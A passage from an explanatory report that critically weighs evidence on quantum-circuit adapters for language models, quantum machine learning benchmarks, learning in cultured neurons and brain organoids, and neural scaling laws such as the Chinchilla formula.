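4. The processor measures both qubits, and repeats the circuit 8,192 times. The share of runs that give each of the four possible readings estimates the square of one amplitude.
5. The classical computer takes the square roots, multiplies by the stored length and gives each number its original sign, because the measurements don't reveal signs.

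Llama then continues as usual. The team measured the adapter's effect by perplexity. A perplexity of 9 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among nine equally likely words. On a standard test made from Wikipedia articles, the adapter lowered Llama's perplexity from 8.877 to 8.752, a drop of 1.4 percent.

The adapter barely changed Llama's score on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, which was 69.3 percent without it and 69.5 percent with it. Aizpurua and colleagues highlight two questions that only the version with the adapter got right, one of them about which planets have rings, but two selected questions are weak evidence of improvement when the overall scores are nearly the same.

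The lower perplexity would be evidence in favour of quantum circuits only if an ordinary adapter of the same size did worse, and the team didn't test one on Llama. The only fully ordinary adapter they tried there had 16.8 million parameters and lowered perplexity by 3.3 percent. They point out that their quantum adapter achieved almost half that reduction with about 2,700 times fewer parameters. But an ordinary adapter with only a few thousand parameters might also achieve much of the larger one's reduction.

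Their experiments on a much smaller model, SmolLM2, do allow a rough comparison between adapters of equal size, and the ordinary ones performed better. The team compressed SmolLM2, which damaged it, and then used adapters of various sizes to repair it. With about 2 million parameters, ordinary adapters reached a perplexity of 33.25 and quantum-compatible ones 33.50 (lower is better). Ordinary adapters with 8.1 million parameters reached 31.37, while quantum-compatible ones with 8.7 million reached 32.14.

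Extra training may also explain part of the gain on Llama. The adapter was trained on a two-billion-token dataset, 22 percent of it from Wikipedia, while the original model received no further training before a test on Wikipedia articles.

A classical computer did all the training in the experiment that Live Science reported under the headline *Scientists trained an AI model using an IBM quantum computer*. It had to calculate the output of every circuit repeatedly, so it could already do everything the quantum processor did later. Aizpurua and colleagues acknowledge that classical computers can simulate these circuits, and they describe the IBM run as a test of feasibility. The circuits rotate groups of four numbers, and each rotation takes a classical computer only 16 multiplications and 12 additions. To process one token, the quantum processor ran its circuits about 8.4 million times in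 total, which took around three minutes and produced a noisy estimate of what 16,384 multiplications would give exactly. A single short exchange took 4 hours and 24 minutes.

The perplexity figures behind Multiverse Computing's (2026) announcement come from classical calculations, since measuring perplexity on the quantum processor (QPU) would have taken far too long. The processor only generated some example answers. The company nevertheless wrote that perplexity improved "with the entire adapter computation executed on the QPU".

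Aizpurua and colleagues expect larger circuits to be more useful. A ten-qubit circuit with 200 layers has about 2,000 adjustable angles, whereas describing an arbitrary rotation of its 1,024 amplitudes classically takes about 524,000 numbers. But 2,000 angles can produce only a small fraction of those rotations, and nobody knows whether the useful ones are among them. Noise is a more immediate problem. When the team simulated the IBM processor's errors, using three-qubit circuits throughout SmolLM2 raised the model's perplexity from about 34 to about 1,200, which makes it useless.

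### The missing comparison

Six months later, several of the same researchers compared quantum circuits with an ordinary network of nearly equal size. In *Multi-head Quantum Neural Networks*, Amoussou, Aizpurua and colleagues (2026) replaced whole layers of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a quantum unit. The unit has 32 eight-qubit circuits, with ordinary trainable arithmetic before and after them, and about 145,000 parameters in total.

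One such unit replaced eight layers, about 16 percent of the model's parameters, and perplexity stayed within about 1 percent of the original. The team chose layers that contribute little to the model's performance, which makes the result less impressive. The unit's simple mixing steps, without any quantum circuits, came within 1 to 3 percent of the full unit's perplexity.

The team therefore also replaced the model's second layer, which matters much more. Deleting that layer raised perplexity from 8.67 to 11.94. Over three training runs, the quantum unit lowered it to an average of 9.31 and the ordinary network to 9.01. In one run, turning off the entanglement between qubits improved the quantum unit's result from 9.23 to 8.99. Fixing the circuits at random angles gave 9.08. These tests used only one or two runs each, but they suggest that the circuits helped by supplying a variety of functions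 for the ordinary arithmetic to combine, which doesn't require entanglement or trained circuits. Amoussou and colleagues claim no quantum advantage.

### What training data can replace

*Power of data in quantum machine learning* (Huang, Broughton and colleagues, 2020) showed that a classical model can sometimes predict a process that classical computers can't simulate in a reasonable time, because examples of the process's behaviour can replace the simulation. So a process being hard to simulate doesn't prove that predicting it requires quantum learning.

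Suppose the input is two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, loaded as amplitudes. A complicated quantum process acts on them together with many other qubits, and the output is the average of some measurement. Quantum operations turn amplitudes into weighted sums of amplitudes, and measurement probabilities are squares, so the output has the form *ax*₁² + *bx*₁*x*₂ + *cx*₂². Calculating *a*, *b* and *c* from a description of the process may be infeasible. But three examples of inputs and their outputs are enough to find them with school algebra and then predict the output for any other input.

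With *p* input numbers there are about *p*²/2 coefficients, so 100 inputs require roughly 5,000 examples. Huang and colleagues prove that a classical model can reduce its average error to ε with a number of examples proportional to *p*²/ε². The examples still have to come from a quantum computer or from nature. Their result weakens Chapman's argument that ordinary computers can't simulate the chemistry inside neurons, since a model may be able to learn from recordings of neurons without simulating that chemistry.

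Data don't always make up for a lack of quantum hardware, because the number of examples required can be enormous. Huang and colleagues describe a learning task, based on a problem related to factoring, on which an error-corrected quantum computer would be provably faster than a classical one. They also developed a test for whether a quantum model could outperform classical models on a particular dataset.

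The test applies to models that predict by comparing new inputs with training examples, using a kernel, a formula that scores how similar two inputs are. A quantum kernel encodes both inputs in qubits and measures how much their states overlap. For *N* training examples, each kernel gives an *N*-by-*N* table of scores, *K*_C for the classical kernel and *K*_Q for the quantum one. The geometric difference *g* is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of √*K*_Q *K*_C⁻¹ √*K*_Q. It is close to 1 when both kernels treat the same examples as similar.

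Huang and colleagues prove an upper limit on each model's average error, and the classical limit is at most *g* times the quantum one. Since these limits shrink with the square root of the number of examples, *N*, a classical model could offset a *g* of 3 with roughly nine times the data. If *g* is small, the classical model should predict about as well as the quantum one whatever the correct answers are, so there is little reason to use a quantum computer. If *g* is close to √*N*, the quantum model would predict more accurately for some set of answers. The researcher must then compare how complicated a function each model needs to fit the real answers, to check whether they are like that.

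The team tested this on pictures of clothing, using simulations of up to 30 qubits. Classical models were best at telling shirts from dresses. The standard quantum kernel performed worse as the number of qubits grew, because in such a large space almost all inputs are equally different from one another. A modified quantum kernel beat the best classical models by more than 20 percent in accuracy, but only after the team replaced the real labels with artificial ones designed to favour it. Even then, its lead shrank as the training data increased.

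### Benchmarks against ordinary models

Until 2024, most published comparisons seemed to favour quantum models. Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld (2024), in *Better than classical?*, found 55 relevant papers whose titles or abstracts used the word "outperform". About 40 percent claimed that a quantum model beat a classical one, and only three found that it didn't.

Publishing only the best results could by itself make quantum models look better than classical ones. Bowles and colleagues imagined 100 researchers who each try 20 quantum models and publish only the best. If quantum models average 55 percent accuracy and classical ones 65 percent, with some random variation, the published quantum models will average 74 percent.

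"Better than Classical? The Subtle Art of Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning Models" tested 12 influential quantum models, chosen by a partly random procedure, on 160 small datasets from six kinds of classification task, simulating up to 18 qubits. Standard classical models did better overall. Removing entanglement from the quantum models often left their performance unchanged or improved it. All three authors worked at Xanadu, a quantum computing company, which makes the negative result more credible.

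More recent studies mostly agree. *Benchmarking Quantum Kernel Support Vector Machines Against Classical Baselines on Tabular Data* (2026) reports 970 experiments on nine datasets, with no statistically significant difference in any of 29 comparisons. Six further experiments on an IBM processor gave nearly the same results as the simulations, so the use of simulation does not explain the lack of a significant difference.

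Siraj, Habib and Ruban (2026), in *Matched but Not Better*, applied Huang and colleagues' test to six medical datasets. The geometric difference was between 2.4 and 4.2, where a value near 17 would have suggested a possible advantage, and no quantum model significantly beat a classical one. Each model's score was the probability that it ranked a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. When its values were assumed to be known exactly, the quantum kernel scored only 0.006 lower than a closely matched classical method. Its score fell by another 0.054 with realistic noise and 1,024 measurements for each pair of patients. Badly chosen input scaling reduced its score to near chance, so poor tuning may also explain some reported failures of quantum models.

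In *Quantum vs. Classical Machine Learning* (2026), Yu, Liu and colleagues found that classical models were more accurate in all five classification comparisons and more reliable in both reinforcement learning comparisons. Some quantum models raised fewer false alarms than the classical ones, though each result comes from a single training run. In *Towards Surrogate Based Dequantization of Quantum Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Rodriguez-Grasa, Jerbi and colleagues have since given conditions under which a classical algorithm provably matches one of these quantum reinforcement learning methods.

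*How Quantum Is the Advantage?* (Gillani, Baig and colleagues, 2026) compared models for detecting attacks on computer networks. Classical models were better overall on all four datasets. But one dataset tested the models on kinds of attack missing from the training data, and there a four-qubit hybrid caught more attacks than the best classical model when false alarms were limited to 1 percent of normal traffic. The difference remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, but it is based on three training runs.

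de Lima, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Advantages and Limitations of Quantum Neural Networks in Regression Tasks*, report a much larger gap on a much simpler problem. A simulated quantum network learned a sine curve from 20 points with an error up to ten million times smaller than that of classical networks, but it did poorly on a function that jumps from 0 to 1. In the comparison by number of layers, the classical networks had one neuron and two parameters per layer, while the quantum network had five parameters per layer.

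The clearest contrary result is in *Do We Really Need Quantum Machine Learning?* (2026), which reports that quantum models read handwritten digits more accurately than classical ones, and that the margin grew with the amount of data. Bowles and colleagues had already warned against relying on these digits. Good classical networks misread only about 0.6 percent of them at full resolution, so a quantum advantage means little unless the quantum model's error rate is lower than that. Quantum researchers usually have to shrink the images, and at 4 by 4 pixels, 70 percent of the test images also appear in the training set.

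Nearly all these benchmarks simulate quantum models on classical computers, so they can't reveal an advantage in speed, or one that appears only in circuits too large to simulate. They test whether small quantum circuits produce functions that suit ordinary data, and so far there is little sign that these functions suit it better than classical models do. The benchmarks also don't measure the saving in memory that Zhao and colleagues proved.

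### Why larger circuits are harder to train

Developers can't simply train bigger circuits, because the signal that guides training tends to vanish as they add qubits. Suppose a circuit turns each of *n* qubits by its own angle, and the goal is for all of them to read 0. At random starting angles, each qubit reads 0 about half the time, so all *n* do so with probability around 1/2ⁿ. For 50 qubits, that is about one in 10¹⁵. If the training program nudges one angle, the circuit will still fail practically every time, so the results won't show whether the nudge helped.

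Scoring each qubit separately solves the problem in this simple case, but not in deep circuits that thoroughly mix the qubits, because almost any setting of the angles leaves each qubit reading 0 about half the time. According to *Quantum Machine Learning for Chemistry and Physics* (2021), McClean first showed in 2018 that the training signal in such circuits shrinks exponentially with the number of qubits. Researchers call the resulting flat regions barren plateaus, and hardware noise can cause them too.

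Training signals can also vanish in ordinary neural networks, but *The Variational Quantum Eigensolver* (2021) describes two differences that make the quantum problem worse. The signal fades with the number of layers in an ordinary network, but with the number of qubits in a quantum circuit. A quantum computer also has to estimate the signal from random measurements. The error falls only with the square root of the number of runs, so detecting a typical signal in a 50-qubit circuit of this kind would take about 10¹⁵ runs. At a million runs a second, a single adjustment to one angle would take 36 years.

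The huge space of quantum states causes barren plateaus. *Barren Plateaus in Variational Quantum Computing* (2024) notes that researchers had hoped this same feature would make quantum models more powerful. Designs that avoid the plateaus restrict a circuit to a small part of that space, which is also why classical computers can often simulate them. Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues (2023), in *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?*, found this in many commonly used designs. The simulation may first need measurements from a quantum computer, but a classical one can then do the training.

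## Experiments with living neurons

Researchers have tried to compute with living neurons in two ways. In feedback experiments, the cells control something, such as a paddle in a video game, and receive electrical signals that depend on how well they do. If the score rises while the surrounding software stays the same, the cells must have changed. In reservoir experiments, the cells turn an input signal into a complicated pattern of firing, and an ordinary computer program learns to interpret the pattern. The program can do all the learning, even if the cells never change. Feedback experiments are therefore the better test of whether living cells learn from fewer examples than digital programs need.

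### Playing Pong with a dish of cells

The best-known feedback experiment is DishBrain, the Pong system from Cortical Labs. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues grew roughly a million brain cells, from mouse embryos or human stem cells, on an electrode array (*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world*, 2022). Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position using the scheme that Chong called a brute-force answer. Software counted the spikes in other regions of the array and moved the paddle up or down depending on which regions were more active.

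The team could not reward cells in a dish with food, so it based the feedback on the free energy principle, a theory of the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who co-wrote the paper. The theory holds that living systems act to make their sensory input more predictable. After a hit, all eight electrodes delivered the same short burst of pulses. After a miss, the cells received four seconds of stimulation at random places and times, and the ball restarted in a random direction. If the theory is right, the cells should shift towards firing patterns that avoid the random stimulation, which in this game are the patterns that hit the ball.

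Over 399 test sessions, both mouse and human cultures had longer rallies in the last 15 minutes of a 20-minute session than in the first five. The controls didn't improve. They included nutrient fluid without cells, cultures that moved the paddle without receiving any signal about the ball, and a simulated paddle that moved at random. Kidney cells, which don't fire, didn't improve either. The human neurons started worse than the dishes without cells, so some of their improvement was catching up, but their average rallies ended up longer than those of every control group.

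The team varied the feedback in another 486 sessions. Cultures that received random stimulation after a miss improved significantly. When the stimulation merely paused after a miss, the cultures didn't improve over time, though they still did better than cultures for which the ball simply bounced and play continued. These results are good evidence that feedback changes how the cells fire, but weaker evidence for Friston's theory, because the conditions also differed in how much stimulation the cells got. Kagan and colleagues call their results on the theory supportive but not conclusive. They also found no robust learning from one day to the next, and the cultures seemed to start again in each session.

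A system can improve at Pong without living cells. *Electro-active polymer hydrogels exhibit emergent memory when embodied in a simulated game environment* (Strong et al., 2024) describes a lifeless gel that improved at a similar game. Stimulation moves charged particles in the gel, and their new positions affect how it responds later, which gives it a crude memory. This doesn't account for the DishBrain result, since the fluid and the kidney cells did not improve under the same conditions. But it does show that even a very simple system can improve at Pong.

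### The dispute over "sentience"

The word "sentience" in the paper's title caused more controversy than the data. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, Balci, Ben Hamed and 28 other scientists (2023) objected to the claim that a single layer of neurons had displayed "intelligent and sentient behavior". Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had meant the word to be deflationary. Their paper defines it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, and they noted that "surprise" and "belief" also have technical meanings in Friston's theory. They also cited a survey that found at least 71 definitions of intelligence.

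A thermostat that learns a household's routine comes close to meeting the study's definition of sentience. Calling the cells sentient in this sense therefore gives no information about whether they feel anything, and very little about what they can do. Seth avoids the word because some writers use it for mere responsiveness and others for experiences that feel good or bad. The neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones, who had no part in the study, called the work robust in an expert reaction from the Science Media Centre (2022). The results didn't surprise her, because neurons in a brain also adapt to their input, and she described the results as "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses".

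### Cultures against learning programs

Comparing how fast the cells and software learn is a better test of the efficiency claim. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025) compared 174 sessions with human cells and 110 with mouse cells against three standard reinforcement learning programs, DQN, A2C and PPO. A culture plays about 70 rallies in a 20-minute session, so each program also got 70 rallies to learn from. The team trained 150 copies of each program from different random starting points.

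The cultures averaged longer rallies than any of the programs, and only the cultures' average rose significantly during the session. Changing the programs' learning rates and other settings made little difference.

Seventy rallies is very little training for programs that change their parameters in small steps. When the team let them train for tens of thousands of rallies, all three overtook the cultures. A culture would need about four days of non-stop play to complete 20,000 rallies, whereas a simulated game can run much faster than real time. Learning from few examples hardly matters for a simulated game, but it is valuable when each example is slow or expensive, as it is for a robot that might break something.

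The programs also had a handicap in two of the three versions of the comparison. In one, as the paper describes it, they received only the changes since the previous frame in four numbers, two for the ball's position and two for the top and bottom of the paddle. They could work out how the ball and the paddle were moving but not whether the ball was above or below the paddle. In another, they received the ball's position on the playing field but nothing about the paddle, so they couldn't work out which way to move it. The cultures' signals, by contrast, gave the ball's height relative to the paddle. The third version, which used pictures of the game, is fairer, although the programs had to learn to interpret 1,600 pixels within 70 rallies.

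Khajehnejad and colleagues argue that if such simple cultures can compete with learning programs, scale alone may not be enough to reach biological performance, and machines may need different algorithms or even a different substrate. But in their own longer runs, the programs needed only more training to win, which is evidence against that conclusion for this task. The team also tried a digital program based on Friston's theory, and it learned faster than the standard ones, which suggests that the learning method matters at least as much as the material.

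An earlier version of the study, *Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency in a Simulated Gameworld* (2024), mentions other programs that build a model of the game and practise inside it, which can reduce the number of real rallies they need. Khajehnejad and colleagues left a comparison with these programs for future work.

### A search through 1,296 settings

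*Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough feedback experiment so far, which used 26 cultures of human neurons on Cortical Labs' CL1 machines. Each culture steered a simulated creature towards food on a 6-by-6 grid. At each step the creature could move forward, turn left or turn right, and the culture received a single "smell" signal that showed whether the food lay to the left, straight ahead, or to the right or behind.

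The software turned this signal into a pulse rate. With one of the better settings, the rates were 4 pulses a second for left, 22 for ahead and 40 for right or behind. Every electrode in a central input area delivered the same pulses. Three output areas, equally far from the centre, represented the three actions, and the software chose the action whose area was most active relative to its resting level. A culture had to learn, for example, to respond to 22 pulses a second with activity in the "forward" area. It received regular bursts of stimulation after good moves and random pulses after bad ones. Nothing outside the cells changed during a trial, so any learning had to happen in the tissue.

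Because nobody knows in advance which pulses suit neurons best, the team varied six properties of the pulses, including strength, length and rate, and tried all 1,296 combinations in short runs of 30 steps. They then tested 64 promising combinations on other cultures for 150 steps, either continuously or in five episodes of 30 steps with two-minute rests. Twelve combinations consistently did better than the baselines. The best cultures scored 1.18 times as much as a DQN program in the single long run and 1.25 times as much in the five short ones. They also scored 3.6 and 5.6 times as much as recordings of cultures that were firing spontaneously and couldn't adapt.

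The controls strongly suggest that the cells contributed to the results. Zhou and colleagues measured how often the action matched the smell. Random choices would match a third of the time. In the top 1 percent of trials with rests, the match rate rose from 39 percent in the first episode to 53 percent in the fifth. Dishes of fluid without neurons stayed around 9 percent, so electrical leakage from the input to the output electrodes can't explain the success. When the team shuffled which area stood for which action in recordings from the best cultures, the average fell to about chance and the upward trend disappeared.

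One shuffle swapped "left" with "right" but kept "forward" in place, and it preserved about two-thirds of the upward trend. So the cultures had mainly learned when to go forward, and had made much less progress in telling left from right. After four episodes the best trials were back at their starting level of 39 percent, so their whole gain came in the last episode.

Selection probably inflates these figures. If 1,296 people each tossed a coin 30 times, the luckiest would get about 24 heads. Testing the 64 shortlisted settings on different cultures removed much of this bias, and the learning reappeared. But the team also picked the best results from that second round and took the headline scores from the same round. The trend was only half as steep in the top 10 percent of trials as in the top 1 percent. Testing the twelve winning settings, fixed in advance, on new cultures in a third round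 would give a less biased estimate.

The team also selected among DQNs, trying about 9,500 configurations and comparing the same top percentage of configurations and cultures. The DQN's network had a layer of only eight artificial neurons. It needed at least four times as many episodes to match the cultures' performance, or about 600 steps, while DQNs usually train for millions of steps. With up to 1,000 episodes, it reached about three-quarters of the maximum score.

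A DQN is an odd choice for this task. There are three possible signals and three possible actions, so a program could keep a table of nine numbers recording how well each action has worked after each signal. In 150 steps it could try each pair about 17 times, which should be enough. A hand-written rule of three lines ("if the food is to the left, turn left", and so on) would need no learning. Zhou and colleagues excluded tables and rules because, they say, these don't capture the complex dynamics of learning in neural networks. That makes sense for a study of how networks learn, but a comparison of hardware should use the best digital method available. Zhou and colleagues all work for Cortical Labs, which sells the CL1, or for Honda's research institute in Europe, so it would be valuable for an independent team to repeat the comparison with a stronger digital method.

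### Organoids that balance a pole

A brain organoid is a small cluster of tissue, grown from stem cells, that resembles part of a developing brain. It can contain several million neurons in three dimensions, whereas the DishBrain cells formed a thin layer. In *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues trained mouse organoids to balance a virtual pole on a moving cart, a task like balancing a ruler on your palm.

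The team first stimulated individual neurons to see which ones influenced which. They chose two neurons to receive the pole's angle, two more to push the cart left or right, and another 5 to 12 for training signals. Each attempt ended when the pole leaned more than 16 degrees. The software then compared the organoid's average performance over the last five attempts with its average over the last 20, and if the organoid was getting worse, it briefly stimulated some of the training neurons. The organoid received no training signals while it was balancing the pole.

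A digital reinforcement learning program acted as the coach, favouring pairs of training neurons whose stimulation had previously improved the organoid's performance. A 15-minute cycle counted as a success if at least a tenth of its attempts lasted more than 20.5 seconds, a threshold based on the best 1 percent of results from a random controller. In a December 2024 version of the paper, which covers 16 organoids, 2.3 percent of cycles succeeded without training signals, 4.4 percent with random ones and 22.8 percent with the coach.

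UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026), about the final version in *Cell Reports*, gives a larger gap, with success rates of 46 percent for the coach and 4.5 percent for random training. The 46 percent appears to come from experiments in which the coach ran in every cycle, since the earlier version reports 45.4 percent for those, whereas the random signals alternated with other conditions. The fairer comparison is 22.8 against 4.4 percent, still a fivefold improvement.

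The coach makes it harder to tell what did the learning. The organoid's responses clearly changed within a cycle, and its later attempts showed a coherent strategy that the early ones lacked. But after a 45-minute rest, its performance fell back to where it had started. The coach's estimates of which pairs worked did last through the whole experiment, but they were stored in an ordinary computer.

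Keith Hengen, a biologist outside the team, was impressed that tissue without dopamine, a body or any senses could adapt at all, and thinks this shows that the capacity is intrinsic to the cortex. David Haussler, a senior author, told UC Santa Cruz that long-term learning will probably need organoids that combine several brain regions. He also said the aim was to study the brain and its diseases, not to replace robot controllers. A digital controller can balance the pole with a short formula that pushes the cart according to the pole's angle and speed.

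### Doom and the decoder problem

In February 2026 Cortical Labs showed about 200,000 human neurons playing Doom, a 1993 game much more complicated than Pong. The player has to move through rooms, find enemies and shoot them. Sean Cole, the independent programmer who wrote the software, used a conventional decoder to translate the neurons' spikes into moves, and warned that the decoder tended to end up playing the game in place of the neurons.

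Every system of this kind needs a decoder. The review *Advanced Brain‐on‐a‐Chip for Wetware Computing* distinguishes decoders that work directly from the spikes from those that use machine learning. The simplest ones count how often neurons fire and convert the rate into an output such as the speed of a robot's wheels. These can't learn, so they can't cause an improvement in performance. A machine-learning decoder is much more flexible and can raise the score by itself. If shooting constantly earns a decent score in Doom, a trainable decoder can learn to do that whatever the neurons do. The score then rises, and in the video the cells seem to be learning to shoot.

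Researchers can test whether the cells contribute to the score by freezing the decoder and seeing whether the score still improves. They can also replace the spikes with random noise, retrain the decoder from scratch, and compare the two scores. If the scores are about the same, the cells contributed nothing. Zhou and colleagues avoided the problem by fixing their decoder from the outset, which was possible because their task had only three actions.

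The difficulty also arises with quantum hardware. When Amoussou and colleagues put quantum circuits inside a language model, the ordinary arithmetic around the circuits did nearly as well without them. In any hybrid of a new substrate and a trainable digital program, researchers have to compare the digital part alone with the whole system before they can credit the substrate.

### Living tissue as a reservoir

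Reservoir experiments test whether neural tissue can make learning easier for a digital program that still does at least part of the learning itself. Suppose the program must detect whether exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is on. It can't do this by adding the inputs with fixed weights and checking whether the total passes a threshold. But if a neuron in the tissue fires only when both inputs are on, and its signal is C, then A + B − 2C equals 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. A large network of neurons produces thousands of such combinations by chance, and the program only has to find useful weights for them.

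Many materials, including nonliving ones, can serve as reservoirs. In 2003 Chrisantha Fernando and Sampsa Sojakka used ripples in a container of water as a reservoir, and a simple program that read the ripples could tell the spoken words "zero" and "one" apart. A successful reservoir shows that the material mixes its inputs in a rich and repeatable way, not that it is intelligent.

Hongwei Cai, Feng Guo and colleagues applied the idea to a human brain organoid in *Brain organoid reservoir computing for artificial intelligence* (2023). Their system, Brainoware, received 240 recordings of eight men pronouncing Japanese vowels and had to identify the speaker, a task that news stories often mislabeled as speech recognition. Accuracy rose from about 51 percent to about 78 percent over two days of training, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. The organoid seems to have changed too, since a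 drug that blocks changes in synapses prevented the improvement. So Brainoware is not a pure reservoir, although a digital program still produced the answers.

In 1999, Mineichi Kudo and colleagues reported 94 percent accuracy with an ordinary classifier on a similar task, telling nine men apart by their Japanese vowels. The recordings and test methods differed, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they show why a reservoir's accuracy means little by itself. The useful comparison is with the same decoder reading the original data directly, since an organoid that loses information makes decoding harder.

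A University of Bristol study, first posted online in August 2025, used organoids to read Braille. An artificial fingertip touched the letters, software converted its signals into electrical pulses, and a decoder identified each letter from the organoid's response. Average accuracy was 61 percent with one organoid and 83 percent with three. The organoids received no feedback about the results, so the experiment didn't test whether they could learn to read.

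The gain from using three organoids is larger than simple voting would produce. If three independent organoids were each right 61 percent of the time, at least two would be right only about 66 percent of the time. The decoder evidently used information in the combined signals that it couldn't get from the organoids' separate outputs. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to build larger systems from many small pieces of tissue, but programs usually gain in this way from additional noisy sensors, whatever the sensors are made of.

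### Why more neurons may not be enough

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 430,000 times as many as the Doom culture and nearly 29,000 times as many as even an organoid with three million. Larger cultures might be far more capable, and Kagan and colleagues suggested in 2022 that general intelligence built from living neurons might in theory arrive before artificial general intelligence, because biology is so efficient.

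But the number of neurons alone doesn't explain the gap. A fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons, fewer than the Doom culture, yet it can fly, walk, find food and court a mate. Evolution shaped the connections between its neurons over hundreds of millions of years, while neurons in a dish connect more or less as they happen to grow. So a small amount of living tissue can do far more than any culture has done so far. The comparison also suggests that someone would have to supply the right structure, and nobody yet knows how to do that in a dish.

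The connection between cells and computer is another bottleneck. In DishBrain, all information about the ball passed through eight electrodes, whereas each human eye sends signals to the brain through about a million nerve fibres. The array that Robbins and colleagues used can record from up to 1,024 places but stimulate at most 32 at once. Their organoids controlled the cart through two neurons. A flat array also records only from the side of the organoid that touches it. In 2026, researchers at Princeton described a three-dimensional device that could reach neurons a flat array misses.

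Organoids in a dish normally have no working blood vessels, so oxygen and nutrients have to seep in from the outside. Once an organoid is more than a few millimetres across, cells at its centre tend to die. Larger organoids would therefore need a blood supply.

### Growing the cells and keeping them alive

A new culture takes months to prepare. The human neurons in Zhou and colleagues' experiments took about 90 days to mature from stem cells. Technicians kept them at 37 degrees and replaced half of their fluid three times a week. During most of the experiments, someone had to change the fluid by hand every day.

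Cultures also die, so Hinton's term "mortal" applies literally to this kind of computer. Kagan and colleagues kept some cultures on their chips for more than three months, and Cortical Labs says the CL1 can keep neurons alive for up to six. At present, the cells lose what they have learned long before they die. The DishBrain cultures relearned the game in each session, and the organoids lost their skill in 45 minutes.

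No two cultures are alike, and this affects the results. In DishBrain, cultures whose activity was too lopsided between the regions that moved the paddle never did better than the controls. Zhou and colleagues had to rearrange their input and output areas because the neurons covered the chips unevenly. Robbins and colleagues picked the neurons for each organoid by hand, partly on the basis of automated tests, and picked different neurons if the organoid never kept the pole up for ten seconds in the first cycle. Performance also drifted over several hours for reasons they couldn't fully explain. By contrast, two new GPUs of the same model will run a program in nearly the same way.

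Living neurons use very little energy, but the electronics and life support around them use much more. In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues report the power use of 67 CL1 units over two days. The median was 22.7 watts, slightly more than a whole human brain needs. If neurons in a dish use as much energy as those in a brain, 200,000 of them need only about 47 millionths of a watt.

Zhou and colleagues contrast the CL1 with a GPU workstation, which may draw around 600 watts. Because a workstation can do far more than steer a creature around 36 squares, it is better to compare the energy used for the same task. With the best settings, each step took a culture 6 to 12 seconds including feedback, so 150 steps took 15 to 30 minutes and used between 20,000 and 41,000 joules. The DQN needed about 600 steps to reach the same score, but its network is so small that a laptop should run them in a few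 seconds. Even ten seconds at 50 watts would use only 500 joules, at least 40 times less than the culture used.

The balance could change if the same equipment supported many more cells, since pumps, heaters and electronics don't have to grow in proportion to the tissue. Adding more units would be impractical, because matching the brain's number of neurons would take 430,000 CL1s and almost 10 megawatts. To match the brain's energy use per neuron, a single unit would have to sustain and exchange signals with nearly 100 billion neurons on the power it now uses for 200,000.

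## Experiments on data, model size and computation

Developers have more than once made artificial neural networks a thousand times larger, which nobody can yet do with today's neuron cultures. They can therefore test at least part of the claim that data and scale are enough. They keep the training method the same, change the amount of data or computation, and measure how much the model improves.

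### How prediction error falls with scale

Most of these experiments measure a model's loss. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its loss on that token is the natural logarithm of 1/*p*, and researchers average this over many tokens. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss, so a loss of 1.95 is a perplexity of about 7.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks of various shapes, with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Nearly all were Transformers, the attention-based design behind today's language models. All the training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and most runs had the same number of training steps.

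The loss fell along smooth curves, whose formulas researchers call scaling laws. When data was plentiful, doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5 percent, whether the model was small or large. Ten times the computation, used in the best way, cut it by about 11 percent. The network's shape hardly mattered, and the loss of a network with 6 wide layers came within 3 percent of that of one with 48 narrower layers. Amodei co-wrote the paper, and the results fit his "big blob of compute" hypothesis well.

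For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 Transformers with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one set of experiments, they fixed the training computation at nine levels and tried a range of model sizes at each, so larger models trained on fewer tokens. At each level, the loss was lowest at some intermediate size, which showed how best to divide that amount of computation between parameters and data.

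Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in computation to enlarge the model, so that ten times the computation would mean 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that parameters and tokens should grow about equally, each by a factor of roughly 3.2 for the same increase. Kaplan's team had mostly trained much smaller models. It had also used the same schedule for shrinking the parameter adjustments regardless of the amount of data, which made short training runs look less effective than they could be.

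DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on the MMLU exam, compared with 60 percent for Gopher.

They summarised their results in a formula:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

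- *L* is the loss the model should have at the end of training.
- *N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of training tokens.
- *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- *A* and α set how much loss the model's limited size adds, and how fast that part shrinks as the model grows.
- *B* and β do the same for the limited amount of data.

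The published values are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, *N* is 70 billion and *N*^0.34 is about 4,870, so the size term is 406.4/4,870, or 0.083. The data term is 410.7 divided by about 2,520, or 0.163. Adding both terms to *E* gives a predicted loss of 1.94.

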